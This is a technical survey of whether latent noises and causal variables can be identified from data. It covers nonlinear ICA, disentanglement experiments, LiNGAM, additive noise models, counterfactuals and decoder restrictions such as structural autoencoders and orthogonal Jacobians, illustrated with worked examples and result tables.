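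Locatello and colleagues expected the result not to surprise readers who know ICA, and Hyvärinen and colleagues describe it as a slight variation on Darmois's construction. The result adds complete mixing. Every entry depends on every factor, though some of that dependence is weak when α is small, whereas Darmois's first variable always depends on just one observed variable. The theorem assumes independent factors, but according to Gresele and colleagues, no fixed prior on the code, however elaborate, is enough for identifiability when the observations are independent draws from one distribution.

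The table compares the codes met so far. Each of them consists of independent standard normals, and each allows perfect reconstruction.

| Code | Value for this case | MCC against the true noises | S after lowering the first entry by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True noises | (1, −0.5) | 1 | (0, −0.5) |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | (0.354, −1.061) | 0.71 | (0.293, −0.621) |
| Darmois, reverse order | (0.671, 0.894) | 0.89 | (0.106, −0.736) |
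| Theorem's map, α = 0.1 | (1.1, −0.2) | 0.80 | (0.2, 0.5) |

The reverse order has a fairly high score of 0.89, even though its code comes from a model with the arrow pointing the wrong way. In the last row, S₂ falls by 1, half as much as under the correct noise code, because the first noise falls by 0.8 while the second rises by 0.6.

### Random seeds and model selection

Locatello and colleagues also tested how methods perform on the data people actually use, which cannot be determined from a theorem about arbitrary data. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six variants of the variational autoencoder that push the code towards independence, each with six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement.

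The methods mostly achieved independence, or at least a lack of correlation, among the entries of codes sampled from the encoder. Stronger regularization generally made these entries less correlated. However, researchers usually use the encoder's mean output as the representation, and for most of the methods its entries became more correlated.

Disentanglement scores depended heavily on the random seed. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of their variance, and the method and regularization strength together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a run with a bad setting and a lucky seed scored higher than an unlucky run with a good setting.

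This matters more because someone with new data cannot use the six measures to pick out the good runs. All six require the true factors or a large number of labels, which that person does not have. Locatello and colleagues therefore checked whether quantities available without labels could replace the measures, including the reconstruction error, the training objective and the estimated dependence among the sampled entries. They found some correlations with the disentanglement scores but no clear pattern.

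They also tried choosing settings on a labeled dataset and transferring them to another dataset. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model, always on a new random seed.

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The right-hand column shows the realistic cases, where the results are not much better than chance. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covers more than 14,000 models on eight datasets and also finds that seeds and settings seem to matter more than the choice of method.

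Two of the datasets, dSprites and Shapes3D, have independent factors, so dependent factors cannot explain the results there. The experiment used only one network architecture and one code size, ten entries, and it does not show that the bad runs had found the particular mixtures in the theorem. I still take it as good evidence that pushing a code towards independence is unreliable even in favourable conditions.

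### Where the mechanisms end and the mixing begins

Now suppose that we have somehow found the true noises. The previous section showed that the coefficient of the arrow from S₁ to S₂ could still take any value, because the mixing function can compensate. The same argument works for whole models. Let f′ be the reduced form of any other SCM without cycles in which the noises and the variables determine each other, and define a new mixing function g′ = g ∘ f_RF ∘ f′⁻¹. Then

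g′(f′(U)) = g(f_RF(U))

for every value of U. The other model may have more arrows, fewer arrows or reversed ones. For example, S′₂ := U₂ and S′₁ := 3S′₂ + U₁ fits the data as well as the true model does.

This freedom matters little to someone who uses the code as noises, because the merged decoder from U to X is the same for every split. Lowering U₁ by 1 changes the image in the same way whichever SCM we assume it contains. The split does matter for an intervention such as "set the second variable to 0". In the true model, this means U₂ = −2 for our case, and the image shows S = (1, 0). In a model without an arrow, the second variable is U₂ itself, so setting it to 0 gives the image of S = (1, 2). The data cannot determine which image is right, because they do not determine what the second variable is.

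A method that aims at the causal variables runs into this directly. Ong and colleagues train an autoencoder whose code is supposed to consist of causal variables. The model predicts each entry from its estimated parents, and the training objective rewards independent residuals, meaning the parts left over after prediction. Their Proposition 1 shows that a wrong code can satisfy this objective. Let S₁ = U₁ and S₂ = h(S₁) + U₂, and compare two encoders:

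- One outputs S₁ and S₂. The model predicts S₂ by h(S₁), and the residuals are U₁ and U₂.
- The other outputs S₁ and S₂ − h(S₁). Its outputs are already independent, so the model predicts nothing, and the residuals are again U₁ and U₂.

The two models have equally independent residuals and, with a flexible decoder, equally good reconstructions. But one contains the arrow from S₁ to S₂ and the other has an empty graph. The empty graph even scores better on the full objective, because that objective includes the edge penalty the method needs to keep the graph simple.

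The second encoder produces the noise code that Ong and colleagues count as a failure. Because the encoder has absorbed the mechanism h, a user cannot tell from the code that changing S₁ changes S₂. The code is a success for someone who wants the noises. The decoder must still contain h to rebuild X. An empty graph over such a code correctly represents the noises as independent, but it should not be read as a graph of S₁ and S₂.

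Still, the proposition does little to help identify the true noises. With Gaussian noises, the rotated pair (R₁, R₂) also gives independent residuals and an empty graph. The true noises are only one of infinitely many independent codes that satisfy the objective.

### Does training avoid the wrong solutions?

Ong and colleagues accept that their objective permits the wrong code, but say that optimization does not find such solutions in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) similarly allows that some models may naturally converge to the true factors rather than to a mixture of them. The architecture and training procedure always bias the learner towards some functions over others. If that bias happens to suit the process that generated the data, the learner may do better than the theorem guarantees.

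The reply may be right, but I think it is weakly supported. In the two-variable model, the true decoder is not obviously simpler than the alternatives. Every code in the first table can be mapped to S linearly, so a general preference for simple functions would not select the noises. Locatello and colleagues found that results depend on the random seed, which also suggests that training often reaches different solutions.

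Gresele and colleagues tested this more directly. They mixed five or seven independent uniform sources with a known nonlinear function and trained invertible networks to maximize the likelihood of the data, with 50 models for each setting. Most models fitted the data well, whether or not training included a penalty on the form of the mixing function, but those trained with the penalty recovered the sources better. Maximizing the fit alone therefore did not give the best recovery, even though the data came from a mixing function that suited the penalty.

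The evidence of Ong and colleagues has two weaknesses. They chose their models' settings using scores that require the true factors, which someone with unlabelled data would not have. And on the pendulum images, where two causes determine two effects, their learned graphs had an average structural Hamming distance of 4.0, the same as an empty graph would have if the true graph has all four arrows. They also mention that earlier work on learning a code and a graph together often ended with an empty graph, and they use a special training schedule to prevent this. An empty graph is the outcome one would expect if the encoder had absorbed the mechanisms, though it can have causes other than Proposition 1, such as a strong penalty on edges early in training.

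### What the theorems leave open

These results show that a good fit and independent entries are not enough to establish that a trained network has the right code, though they don't prove that any particular network's code is wrong. They assume that the data are independent draws from a single distribution of X and that the mixing function is only required to be smooth and invertible.

Dropping either assumption can make the noises identifiable. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA with Unconditional Priors* restricts the mixing function, for instance to those whose Jacobian has orthogonal columns, and proves that independent sources are then identifiable up to permutation and elementwise functions. Time series and labels also help, because the code must then be independent across many time lags or under many conditions at once, and a code that is independent in one case will usually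 be dependent in another. Such results can remove the uncertainty about U, but learning the causal variables as well requires further information about S, most simply measurements of S itself.

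## Can the noises be recovered when the causal variables are observed?

Suppose we can measure the causal variables S directly, as in a table of people's heights and foot lengths. Then we no longer have to account for the mixing function g, and only the noises in S = f_RF(U) are hidden. The data can still be ambiguous, because Darmois's construction also applies to S and gives different independent variables for different orders of the variables. With assumptions about the mechanisms or the noises, we can identify the right order and then recover the noises.

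### Linear mechanisms

If every mechanism is linear, the model is S = BS + U, where the entry of B in row i and column j is the direct effect of Sⱼ on Sᵢ. Solving for S gives

S = (I − B)⁻¹U

This is linear ICA with the mixing matrix (I − B)⁻¹, so ICA recovers the noises up to order and scale if at most one is Gaussian. Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues use this result to recover B as well, with a method called LiNGAM, in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (2006).

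This example uses the earlier two-variable model, but with noises that are uniform between −1 and 1. ICA looks for an unmixing matrix W that makes the entries of WS independent. By convention, it scales these entries to variance 1, and their order and signs are arbitrary. It might return a W with the rows (3.46, −1.73) and (1.73, 0). LiNGAM then proceeds as follows.

1. Reorder the rows so that no diagonal entry is zero. Here the second diagonal entry is zero, so the rows must swap, which gives (1.73, 0) and (3.46, −1.73).
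2. Divide each row by its diagonal entry. This gives (1, 0) and (−2, 1).
3. Subtract the result from the identity matrix. B has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), so there is one arrow, from S₁ to S₂, with the coefficient 2.
4. Find an order of the variables in which all nonzero entries of B lie below the diagonal. Here it is S₁, S₂.

Multiplying S by the matrix from step 2 gives the noises in their original scale, S₁ = U₁ and S₂ − 2S₁ = U₂.

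Step 1 works because the graph has no cycles, so only one order of the rows has no zeros on the diagonal. In real estimates no entry is exactly zero, so LiNGAM chooses the order that minimizes the sum of 1/|Wᵢᵢ|. If ICA had estimated the zero as 0.02, the sum would be about 50 for the wrong order and about 1.2 for the right one.

With cycles, the rows of the unmixing matrix may have several valid orders. For example, let S₁ := 0.5S₂ + U₁ and S₂ := 0.5S₁ + U₂. Swapping the two rows gives a model that fits equally well but has both coefficients equal to 2. ICA still finds the two noises, but not which variable each belongs to. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (Sharifian, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2025) shows that a perfect intervention on a variable identifies its row.

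Gaussian noises cause a different problem, which is easiest to see by regressing in both directions. With uniform noises, regressing S₂ on S₁ leaves the residual U₂, which ranges from −1 to 1 whatever the value of S₁. Regressing S₁ on S₂ gives a slope of 0.4 and leaves the residual S₁ − 0.4S₂ = 0.2U₁ − 0.4U₂. This residual is uncorrelated with S₂ but depends on it, so only the true direction leaves an independent residual. For example, the residual must be −0.2 when S₂ takes its largest value, 3, because both noises are then 1, but it can be anything between −0.5 and 0.5 when S₂ is 0.

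With Gaussian noises, a residual that is uncorrelated with the regressor is also independent of it, so both causal directions pass the independence test. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, state that a two-variable linear model with a nonzero coefficient can be reversed only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian.

They also report an exception for linear Gaussian models whose noises all have the same variance. The original two-variable model qualifies, since both its noises have variance 1. In the reversed model the noises have variances of 5 and 0.2, so assuming equal variances rules it out. But whether this assumption holds depends on the units. If we measure S₂ in units half as large, the variance of its noise becomes 4 and the assumption fails.

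In simulations with up to eight variables, *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2012) found that the estimates of B often failed on small datasets but were nearly exact on large ones. The ICA step can also get stuck in a local optimum, so different starting points may give different graphs. A user can check whether the estimated B is close to triangular for some ordering of the variables, and whether the estimated noises are independent. Passing both checks is encouraging, but only experiments can confirm the model.

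### Additive noise

An additive noise model allows nonlinear effects of the causes:

Sᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ) + Uᵢ

If we know the graph, we can regress each variable on its parents, and the residual is the noise up to a constant. If we do not, we can look for the direction that leaves independent residuals, as in the linear case. Curvature can now reveal the direction even when all the noises are Gaussian.

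Suppose S₂ := S₁² + U₂, with standard normal noises. For any value of S₂, positive and negative values of S₁ are equally likely, so the best prediction of S₁ from S₂ is always 0 and the residual is S₁ itself. This residual depends on S₂: if S₂ = 9, for example, S₁ is probably near 3 or −3. Because of this dependence, no additive noise model fits in the reverse direction.

Reversible models are rare. For a fixed function and noise distribution, Peters and colleagues show under a mild condition that the distributions of the cause that allow a reversed model all lie in a three-dimensional space, while the space of all continuous distributions has infinitely many dimensions.

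Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, list all the exceptions for two variables, assuming smooth functions and a noise density that is positive everywhere. For S₂ := f(S₁) + U₂ they are:

| Noise U₂ | Cause S₁ | Function f |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | linear |
| log-mix-lin-exp | log-mix-lin-exp | linear |
| log-mix-lin-exp | exponential in one tail | monotonic, flattening out in one direction |
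| log-mix-lin-exp | generalized mixture of two exponentials | monotonic, flattening out in one direction |
| generalized mixture of two exponentials | exponential in both tails | monotonic, flattening out in one direction |

A log-mix-lin-exp density has a logarithm of the form c₁e^(c₂v) + c₃v + c₄. A generalized mixture of two exponentials has a density proportional to (c₁e^(c₂v) + c₃e^(c₄v)) raised to some power. These conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. In a linear example from Peters and colleagues, reversal also requires one constant in the cause's density to match the slope times a constant in the noise's density, so the exceptions outside the linear Gaussian case look like coincidences. A function that takes the same value at two different points, such as the square above, is never an exception.

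Zhang and Hyvärinen prove their result for the broader post-nonlinear model, S₂ := h(f(S₁) + U₂), where the invertible function h may represent distortion by a measuring instrument. The noise U₂ is h⁻¹(S₂) − f(S₁). They estimate it by training two neural networks, one for each term, to make the difference as independent of S₁ as possible. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe another extension, in which the causes also change the size of the noise, and the causal direction is identifiable under very general conditions.

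With more than two variables, the causal graph can remain unidentifiable even when each pair avoids the exceptions. Peters and colleagues give an example in which S₁ is uniform and affects both S₂ and S₃ nonlinearly, while S₃ depends linearly on S₂, with Gaussian noises for S₂ and S₃. Neither S₂ nor S₃ is Gaussian overall, but for any fixed value of S₁ they form a linear Gaussian model, so the arrow between them can be reversed. The theorem for larger graphs therefore puts its conditions on such conditional distributions.

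Testing every graph is impractical, since seven variables allow more than a billion. Peters and colleagues instead regress each variable on all the others and place the variable whose residual depends least on the others last in the causal order. They remove it, repeat the procedure on the rest, and then drop unnecessary arrows. With unlimited data and perfect tests, this finds the right graph. In practice, an early mistake affects all later steps, and testing whether a residual depends on many variables at once requires a very large sample.

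### General mechanisms

If neither the mechanisms nor the noises are restricted, any two variables can be modeled with either one as the cause. Data from several conditions can provide additional information if the noise distributions change across conditions but the mechanisms do not. *Causal Discovery with General Non-Linear Relationships Using Non-Linear ICA* (Monti, Zhang and Hyvärinen, 2019) uses such data in a method called NonSENS.

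The method first trains a neural network to classify which condition each observation came from. Under the method's assumptions, the network's last hidden layer contains linear mixtures of functions of the individual noises, which linear ICA then separates. The method then tests each of the two variables, S₁ and S₂, for independence from each of the two estimated noises, U₁ and U₂. If S₁ causes S₂, then S₁ depends only on U₁, while S₂ depends on both noises. Exactly one of the four tests should therefore find independence, and the variable in that test is the cause.

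The guarantee requires data from at least three conditions, no hidden common causes, and noises from a particular family of distributions. With unlimited data, the method then finds the cause with probability 1 − α, where α is the significance level of the tests. However, Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that in the simplest models, ICA of this kind recovers only the squares of the noises. U₂² is enough to find the causal direction, but not the sign of U₂.

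For larger graphs, Reizinger et al. (2023), in *Jacobian-Based Causal Discovery with Nonlinear ICA*, replace the independence tests with derivatives. Consider the map from S to U, which undoes the reduced form. If we differentiate Sᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ) with respect to another variable Sⱼ, keeping the rest of S fixed, the left side is zero, and rearranging gives

∂Uᵢ/∂Sⱼ = −(∂fᵢ/∂Sⱼ) / (∂fᵢ/∂Uᵢ)

The derivative of fᵢ with respect to Sⱼ is zero if Sⱼ is not a parent of Sᵢ, because fᵢ then does not depend on Sⱼ. If Sⱼ is a parent, the derivative is nonzero except perhaps at isolated points. The pattern of zeros in the Jacobian therefore determines the graph.

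In linear models, the Jacobian of the map from S to U is I − B, the matrix that LiNGAM estimates. In the earlier three-variable chain, U₃ = S₃ − 3S₂, so the last row of this Jacobian is (0, −3, 1). The zero corresponds to the missing arrow from S₁ to S₃.

Nonlinear ICA may reorder the noises and transform each one separately. Each transformation only multiplies a row of the Jacobian by a nonzero number, which preserves the zeros. Because there are no cycles, the order of the rows can again be determined. Reizinger et al. tested their method on synthetic datasets, and it outperformed earlier methods in most settings.

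Recovering the graph can take much less data than recovering the noises. According to *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, a base dataset and data from two other environments are enough to identify a graph of any size. This result requires Gaussian noises, a smooth and invertible reduced form, and noise variances that change sufficiently across environments while the mechanisms stay the same. Nonlinear ICA with a general mixing function usually requires a number of environments proportional to the number of variables.

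The proof looks at the single point where every noise equals its mean. Let J be the Jacobian of the map from S to U at that point. For each of the two other environments, we take the matrix of second derivatives of log p(S) in the base data and subtract the corresponding matrix for that environment. The differences are

M₁ = JᵀΩ₁J and M₂ = JᵀΩ₂J

where Ω₁ and Ω₂ are diagonal because the noises are independent. We can compute M₁ and M₂ from the distributions of S alone, and

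M₁⁻¹M₂ = J⁻¹(Ω₁⁻¹Ω₂)J

The columns of J⁻¹ are therefore eigenvectors of a known matrix. If the diagonal entries of Ω₁⁻¹Ω₂ are all different, these eigenvectors are unique up to order and scale, and so are the rows of J. That is enough to find the zeros in J. The proof does not recover the noises, because J is known at only one point.

### From the graph to the noises

Once we know the graph, a short argument gives the noises without ICA. Assume that the variables are continuous and that each mechanism is strictly increasing in its own noise. Let Sᵢ take the value s = fᵢ(pa, u), where pa stands for the values of its parents and u for the value of its noise. Then

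P(Sᵢ ≤ s | PAᵢ = pa) = P(fᵢ(pa, Uᵢ) ≤ fᵢ(pa, u)) = P(Uᵢ ≤ u)

The first step holds because Uᵢ is independent of the parents, which are functions of other noises. The second holds because fᵢ is increasing. The left side is the conditional distribution function of Sᵢ given its parents, which we can estimate from data. The right side is the noise's own distribution function, Fᵢ(u). We therefore recover Fᵢ(Uᵢ), which is the noise up to an increasing elementwise function.

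In the model with standard normal noises, S₂ given S₁ = 1 is normal with mean 2 and variance 1. If S = (1, 1.5), the probability of a value of S₂ at or below 1.5 is Φ(−0.5) = 0.31, so the noise of S₂ is at its 31st percentile. If S₁ were height and S₂ foot length, this person's feet would be longer than those of 31% of people of the same height.

This calculation is Darmois's construction with the variables taken in causal order. It also works for Gaussian noises, because the graph rules out alternative noises such as the rotated pair (R₁, R₂) from the previous section. That pair would make S₁ depend on two noises, but S₁ has no parents and so can depend only on its own noise. The argument fails if the graph omits a common cause of Sᵢ and one of its parents, because Uᵢ would then depend on that parent.

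### Counterfactuals

We can compute a counterfactual from the percentile alone, without knowing Fᵢ. To find S₂ under do(S₁ = 0), we take the 31st percentile of S₂ among cases with S₁ = 0. S₂ is standard normal in those cases, so the answer is −0.5, as in the three-step calculation from the first section. In a larger graph, we repeat this for each affected variable in causal order, using the new values of its parents. This requires enough data near both the old and the new parent values.

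Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, describe in general how much we must know about the noises. Two SCMs with a shared causal order are exogenously isomorphic if invertible elementwise functions ψᵢ turn the noise distribution of one into that of the other, and

f′ᵢ(pa, ψᵢ(uᵢ)) = fᵢ(pa, uᵢ)

for every variable and all parent values. For instance, we could replace the normal noise U₂ with the uniform noise U′₂ = Φ(U₂) and write S₂ := 2S₁ + Φ⁻¹(U′₂). Isomorphic models give the same answer to every counterfactual question, because matching noise values produce the same outcome under any intervention.

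By the percentile argument, two models are isomorphic if they have increasing mechanisms, the same causal order and the same distribution of S. Chen and Du call models of this kind triangular monotonic SCMs. The causal normalizing flows of Javaloy and colleagues build this form into an invertible neural network.

Bijective SCMs, which Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues studied earlier, require only that each mechanism be invertible in its noise for fixed parents. This alone does not determine counterfactuals. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, compare two models with standard normal noises and S₁ := U₁:

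- In one, S₂ := U₂.
- In the other, S₂ := U₂ when S₁ is positive and S₂ := −U₂ when it is negative.

S₂ is standard normal in both models whatever the value of S₁, so the two models also give the same distribution under every intervention. But if we observe S = (1, 0.8) and ask what S₂ would have been under do(S₁ = −1), the answer is 0.8 in the first model and −0.8 in the second.

The same ambiguity affects additive noise models with symmetric noise. If S₂ := S₁² + U₂ fits the data perfectly, so does a model that reverses the sign of U₂ when S₁ is negative. So even if an additive noise model leads to the right graph, its counterfactuals may be wrong. Peters and colleagues construct another pair of models that match on all interventions but differ on a counterfactual, and they do not claim to predict counterfactuals.

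Tan and colleagues replace monotonicity with the weaker condition that the function translating one model's noise into another's is the same for all parent values. For invertible mechanisms, they prove that this is equivalent to exogenous isomorphism. However, we cannot verify the condition from data on S. For any continuous mechanism that changes direction, the conditional percentiles define an increasing mechanism that fits equally well, so we need something other than fit to rule out one of the two.

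Tan and colleagues also train a network that can represent changes of direction. On simulated mechanisms that switch sign at a threshold, its mean squared error on counterfactuals was 0.16, versus 0.73 for a monotonic model. Because a monotonic model could fit the same distributions, the improvement must come from the network's form and training penalties. These may suit the simulations better than other data.

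### Mechanisms that are not invertible in the noise

If several noise values give the same outcome, we cannot tell which one occurred, even if we know the correct mechanism. This is sometimes harmless. In S₂ := S₁ + U₂², for example, the sign of U₂ never affects anything, so we can treat U₂² as the noise.

With binary variables, the loss usually matters. Let S₁ record whether a patient took a drug and S₂ whether the patient recovered, and suppose a randomized trial finds recovery rates of 60% with the drug and 30% without it. For a patient who took the drug and recovered, the probability that they would have recovered without it is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 if everyone who recovers without the drug would also recover with it, and 0 if no one would recover in both cases. The trial is compatible with any value from 0 to 0.5.

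In one possible model, U₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the patient recovers if U₂ is at most 0.3 + 0.3S₁. If the patient recovers with the drug (S₁ = 1), we learn only that U₂ is at most 0.6, so under this model the probability that they would have recovered without the drug is 0.5. This result depends on the assumption that a single threshold governs recovery, which a larger trial would not test.

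## Can the form of the decoder identify the noises?

With images we cannot measure S, and an unrestricted decoder can compensate for almost any mixing of the noises. Researchers have therefore tried restricting the decoder. Some copy the layout of an SCM in the network's architecture and rely on experiments to show that this helps. Others put a mathematical condition on the decoder and prove which codes can satisfy it.

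### A decoder laid out like a causal model

The structural autoencoder of Leeb and colleagues has an ordinary encoder and a structural decoder. An ordinary decoder reads the whole code at its first layer. In a structural decoder, each part of the code enters at a layer of its own:

Sᵢ := fᵢ(Sᵢ₋₁, Uᵢ)

This looks like an SCM assignment with one parent, but Sᵢ is a feature map, a stack of number grids (channels) that the decoder gradually turns into an image. The starting map S₀ is learned and is the same for every image.

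1. Cut the code into segments. A code with 12 entries might give 12 segments of one entry or 4 segments of three.
2. Feed the first segment into a small network, which outputs a scale and a bias for each channel.
3. Multiply every pixel of each channel by its scale and add its bias.
4. Pass the result through convolution layers, which combine neighbouring pixels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next segment, until the last layers output the image.

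Early segments pass through more layers than late ones, so they can have more complicated effects on the image. At the start of training every scale is about 1 and every bias about 0, so a segment has almost no effect until training changes these values. The training objective is the reconstruction error alone, with no penalty on the code.

Leeb and colleagues point out that a chain of feature maps can represent any graph without cycles if each map is large enough to carry the earlier variables. This flexibility also prevents the layout from identifying the noises. Consider the two-variable model with a two-channel feature map. If the code contains the true noises, the first segment can set the channels to (U₁, 2U₁) and the second can add (0, U₂). If it contains the rotated noises, the first segment can set them to (0.707R₁, 2.121R₁) and the second can add (−0.707R₂, −0.707R₂). Both decoders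 use only biases and produce the same S.

The order of the segments is also uninformative, because the decoder could just as well start with (0, U₂) and add (U₁, 2U₁) later. Both examples support Leeb and colleagues' warning that the learned SCM may not match the true one.

### Hybrid sampling

A variational autoencoder generates new images from codes drawn from its prior. The structural autoencoder has no prior, so Leeb and colleagues use hybrid sampling, which extends the hybridization described earlier. They store the codes of 128 random training images and build each new code by taking each segment from a randomly chosen stored code. With 12 segments there are 128¹² possible codes, about 2 × 10²⁵.

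The method assumes that the segments are independent, because it ignores which values occurred together. If two segments are strongly correlated, many hybrids will combine values that never occurred together in training, and the decoder may turn them into poor images. Sampling from a prior can fail too, because the prior may cover regions where the encoder never puts a code. The second problem seems to have been larger in the experiments of Leeb and colleagues, where even variational autoencoders consistently generated better images from hybrid codes than from their own prior.

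Good hybrids do not show that a code contains the true noises. R₁ and R₂ are also independent, so hybrids of the rotated code follow the same distribution as hybrids of the true code, and the images are just as realistic.

### Experiments with the structural decoder

Leeb and colleagues compared several autoencoders on 3D-Shapes, a dataset of rendered images that each show one object in a coloured room. These are the scores in the final version of their paper:

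| Model | DCI disentanglement | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|
| Structural autoencoder, 12 segments | 0.974 | 0.537 |
| Structural autoencoder, 4 segments | 0.740 | 0.209 |
| Ladder autoencoder, 12 segments | 0.832 | 0.553 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.314 | 0.138 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.307 | 0.092 |
| Every layer sees the whole code | 0.299 | 0.062 |

(An earlier version gave DCI scores of 0.999 for the 12-segment model, 0.829 for the ladder model, 0.441 for the variational autoencoder and 0.272 for the model in the last row.)

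The ladder autoencoder also feeds segments in at different depths, but it keeps the variational prior and has an encoder that mirrors the decoder. It came second on DCI and was slightly ahead on the mutual information gap. The last row is the most useful comparison, because that model differs from the structural autoencoder only in giving each layer the whole code. Keeping the segments apart seems to account for most of the gain. The lower scores with four segments are partly an artefact, since both measures score single entries and the entries within a segment can mix.

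The scores were lower on MPI3D, a dataset of images of a robot arm holding an object. The 12-segment model with the structural decoder reached a DCI score of 0.642 on simple renderings, 0.411 on realistic ones and 0.374 on photographs. The 12-segment ladder model reached 0.414, 0.220 and 0.291, but had the larger mutual information gap on the photographs. The earlier version of the paper lists a six-segment ladder model with a DCI score of 0.410 on the photographs, so the structural decoder's lead there is doubtful.

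All these datasets have independent factors by design, so the noises and the causal variables are equivalent. The high score on 3D-Shapes is good evidence that the architecture helps separate independent factors, but it doesn't show whether the same decoder would find the noises if one factor influenced another.

On photographs of celebrities, where nobody designed the factors, the first quarter of the code mostly affected expression, and the later quarters affected, in order, the orientation and features of the face, hairstyle, and colour. I would expect this order if complicated visual effects need more layers, and I see no reason to read it as causal.

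Leeb and colleagues also tested how well the models adapt to a new shape. They first trained the models on 3D-Shapes without any balls, then continued training on the full dataset while updating only the encoder, only the decoder, or both. The table gives the mean squared error (times 1,000) on ball images held out of both training stages.

| Model | No update | Encoder only | Decoder only | Both |
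|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural, 12 segments | 13.21 | 7.70 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Ladder, 12 segments | 18.37 | 7.69 | 1.55 | 0.62 |
| Variational | 12.97 | 8.78 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Plain | 11.81 | 7.31 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Without an update, the models tended to draw a cylinder instead of the ball. Updating the decoder fixed most of the error in every model, and the plain autoencoder did about as well as the structural one. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the structural decoder had learned mechanisms that adapt more easily. A sharper test would update only the layer that handles shape.

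### Orthogonal influences

Independent mechanism analysis, a restriction with some theoretical support, requires the columns of the mixing function's Jacobian to be orthogonal at every point. Column i describes how the observation changes when source i changes slightly. Gresele and colleagues motivate the condition with the example of microphones recording several speakers in a room. The speakers' positions determine how each voice affects the recordings, and these positions should not be fine-tuned to one another. One justification for orthogonality is that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to orthogonal.

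With as many observed variables as sources, the following contrast measures how far a mixing function J is from satisfying the condition at a given point, where J now stands for its Jacobian and ∂x/∂uᵢ for the columns:

c = Σᵢ log ‖∂x/∂uᵢ‖ − log |det J|

The sum is the log-volume of a box whose sides have the lengths of the columns. The last term is the log-volume of the slanted box that the columns span. So c is zero if the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. Reordering the sources or transforming each one separately does not change c, so the contrast leaves exactly the ambiguity that nonlinear ICA allows.

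Gresele and colleagues prove that Darmois's construction gives a positive average contrast whenever some observed variables are dependent. They also prove that the four-step rotation raises the contrast above zero if the mixing function preserves angles and the rotation mixes a non-Gaussian source with others. When they learned Darmois solutions for 1,000 random mixtures of two sources, every contrast was clearly above zero.

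These results exclude two well-known families of wrong codes, but others remain. Consider a point in the plane with polar coordinates r and θ:

x = (r cos θ, r sin θ)

The columns of the Jacobian are (cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ), which are orthogonal. If θ is uniform and r is independent of θ and has a suitable distribution, x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normals. The codes (r, θ) and (x₁, x₂) then both have independent entries and decoders whose Jacobians have orthogonal columns, although x₁ depends on both r and θ. Any theorem that guarantees full recovery from orthogonal columns, such as the one in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA with Unconditional Priors*, therefore needs further assumptions to exclude this case.

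For the noises of an SCM there is a more basic difficulty. Suppose S₁ and S₂ change the image in orthogonal directions and by equal amounts, perhaps because each moves an object of its own. In the two-variable model, raising U₁ by 1 raises S₁ by 1 and S₂ by 2, while raising U₂ by 1 affects only S₂. The columns for the noises are (1, 2) and (0, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.89, and the contrast is log √5, about 0.80. Now compare the principal components of S, scaled to variance 1:

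P₁ = 0.92U₁ + 0.38U₂
P₂ = 0.38U₁ − 0.92U₂

The mixed noises are independent standard normals, and their columns are orthogonal, so their contrast is zero. Minimizing the contrast would therefore select this mixture over the true noises.

The same problem arises for any graph with arrows. The Jacobian of the reduced form is triangular, and an invertible triangular matrix has orthogonal columns only if it is diagonal, which means that the graph has no arrows. If the graph has arrows, the decoder can satisfy the condition only if the mixing function happens to restore the orthogonality that the mechanisms remove, and the principle is meant to exclude such fine-tuning. The condition is more plausible for g, the map from causal variables to pixels, but then the sources are the causal variables, which are usually dependent.

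Two papers extend the idea, one toward images and the other to dependent variables. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) allows more observed variables than sources and shows that the condition still avoids several kinds of non-identifiability. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) also states that orthogonality is too weak in the most general case. It applies the condition to an easier problem, in which the code is already correct up to an invertible linear map and the components may be dependent.

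### Rigid and flexible decoders

A restriction on the decoder has to be strict enough to exclude wrong codes and loose enough to fit real data. In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) study this trade-off for three classes of mixing functions, assuming independent sources in each case.

| Class | Condition on the Jacobian | What the data determine | What remains ambiguous |
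|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | columns orthogonal and equally long | every source | order, signs, shifts and one common scale |
| Orthogonal | columns orthogonal | smooth local changes to a known mixing function | at least elementwise functions, and more in cases like the polar one |
| Volume-preserving | determinant 1 | too little to separate the sources | infinitely many mixtures of them |

The result for conformal maps assumes at most one Gaussian source and fairly regular densities. With two sources, the proof also requires each to have a bounded range and a density that stays away from zero on that range.

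The local result for orthogonal maps assumes that we know the mixing function at the start and that it then changes smoothly while staying orthogonal. If we also know how it behaves near the edges of the sources' range, the data determine the change everywhere else. So nobody can gradually deform the true solution into a wrong one in the interior, but a wrong solution may still exist far away from it. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that typical orthogonal mixtures are identifiable, but they do not prove it. Their general version of the polar example covers every smooth distribution of X that is unchanged by rotation, which they regard as a special case rather than a serious obstacle.

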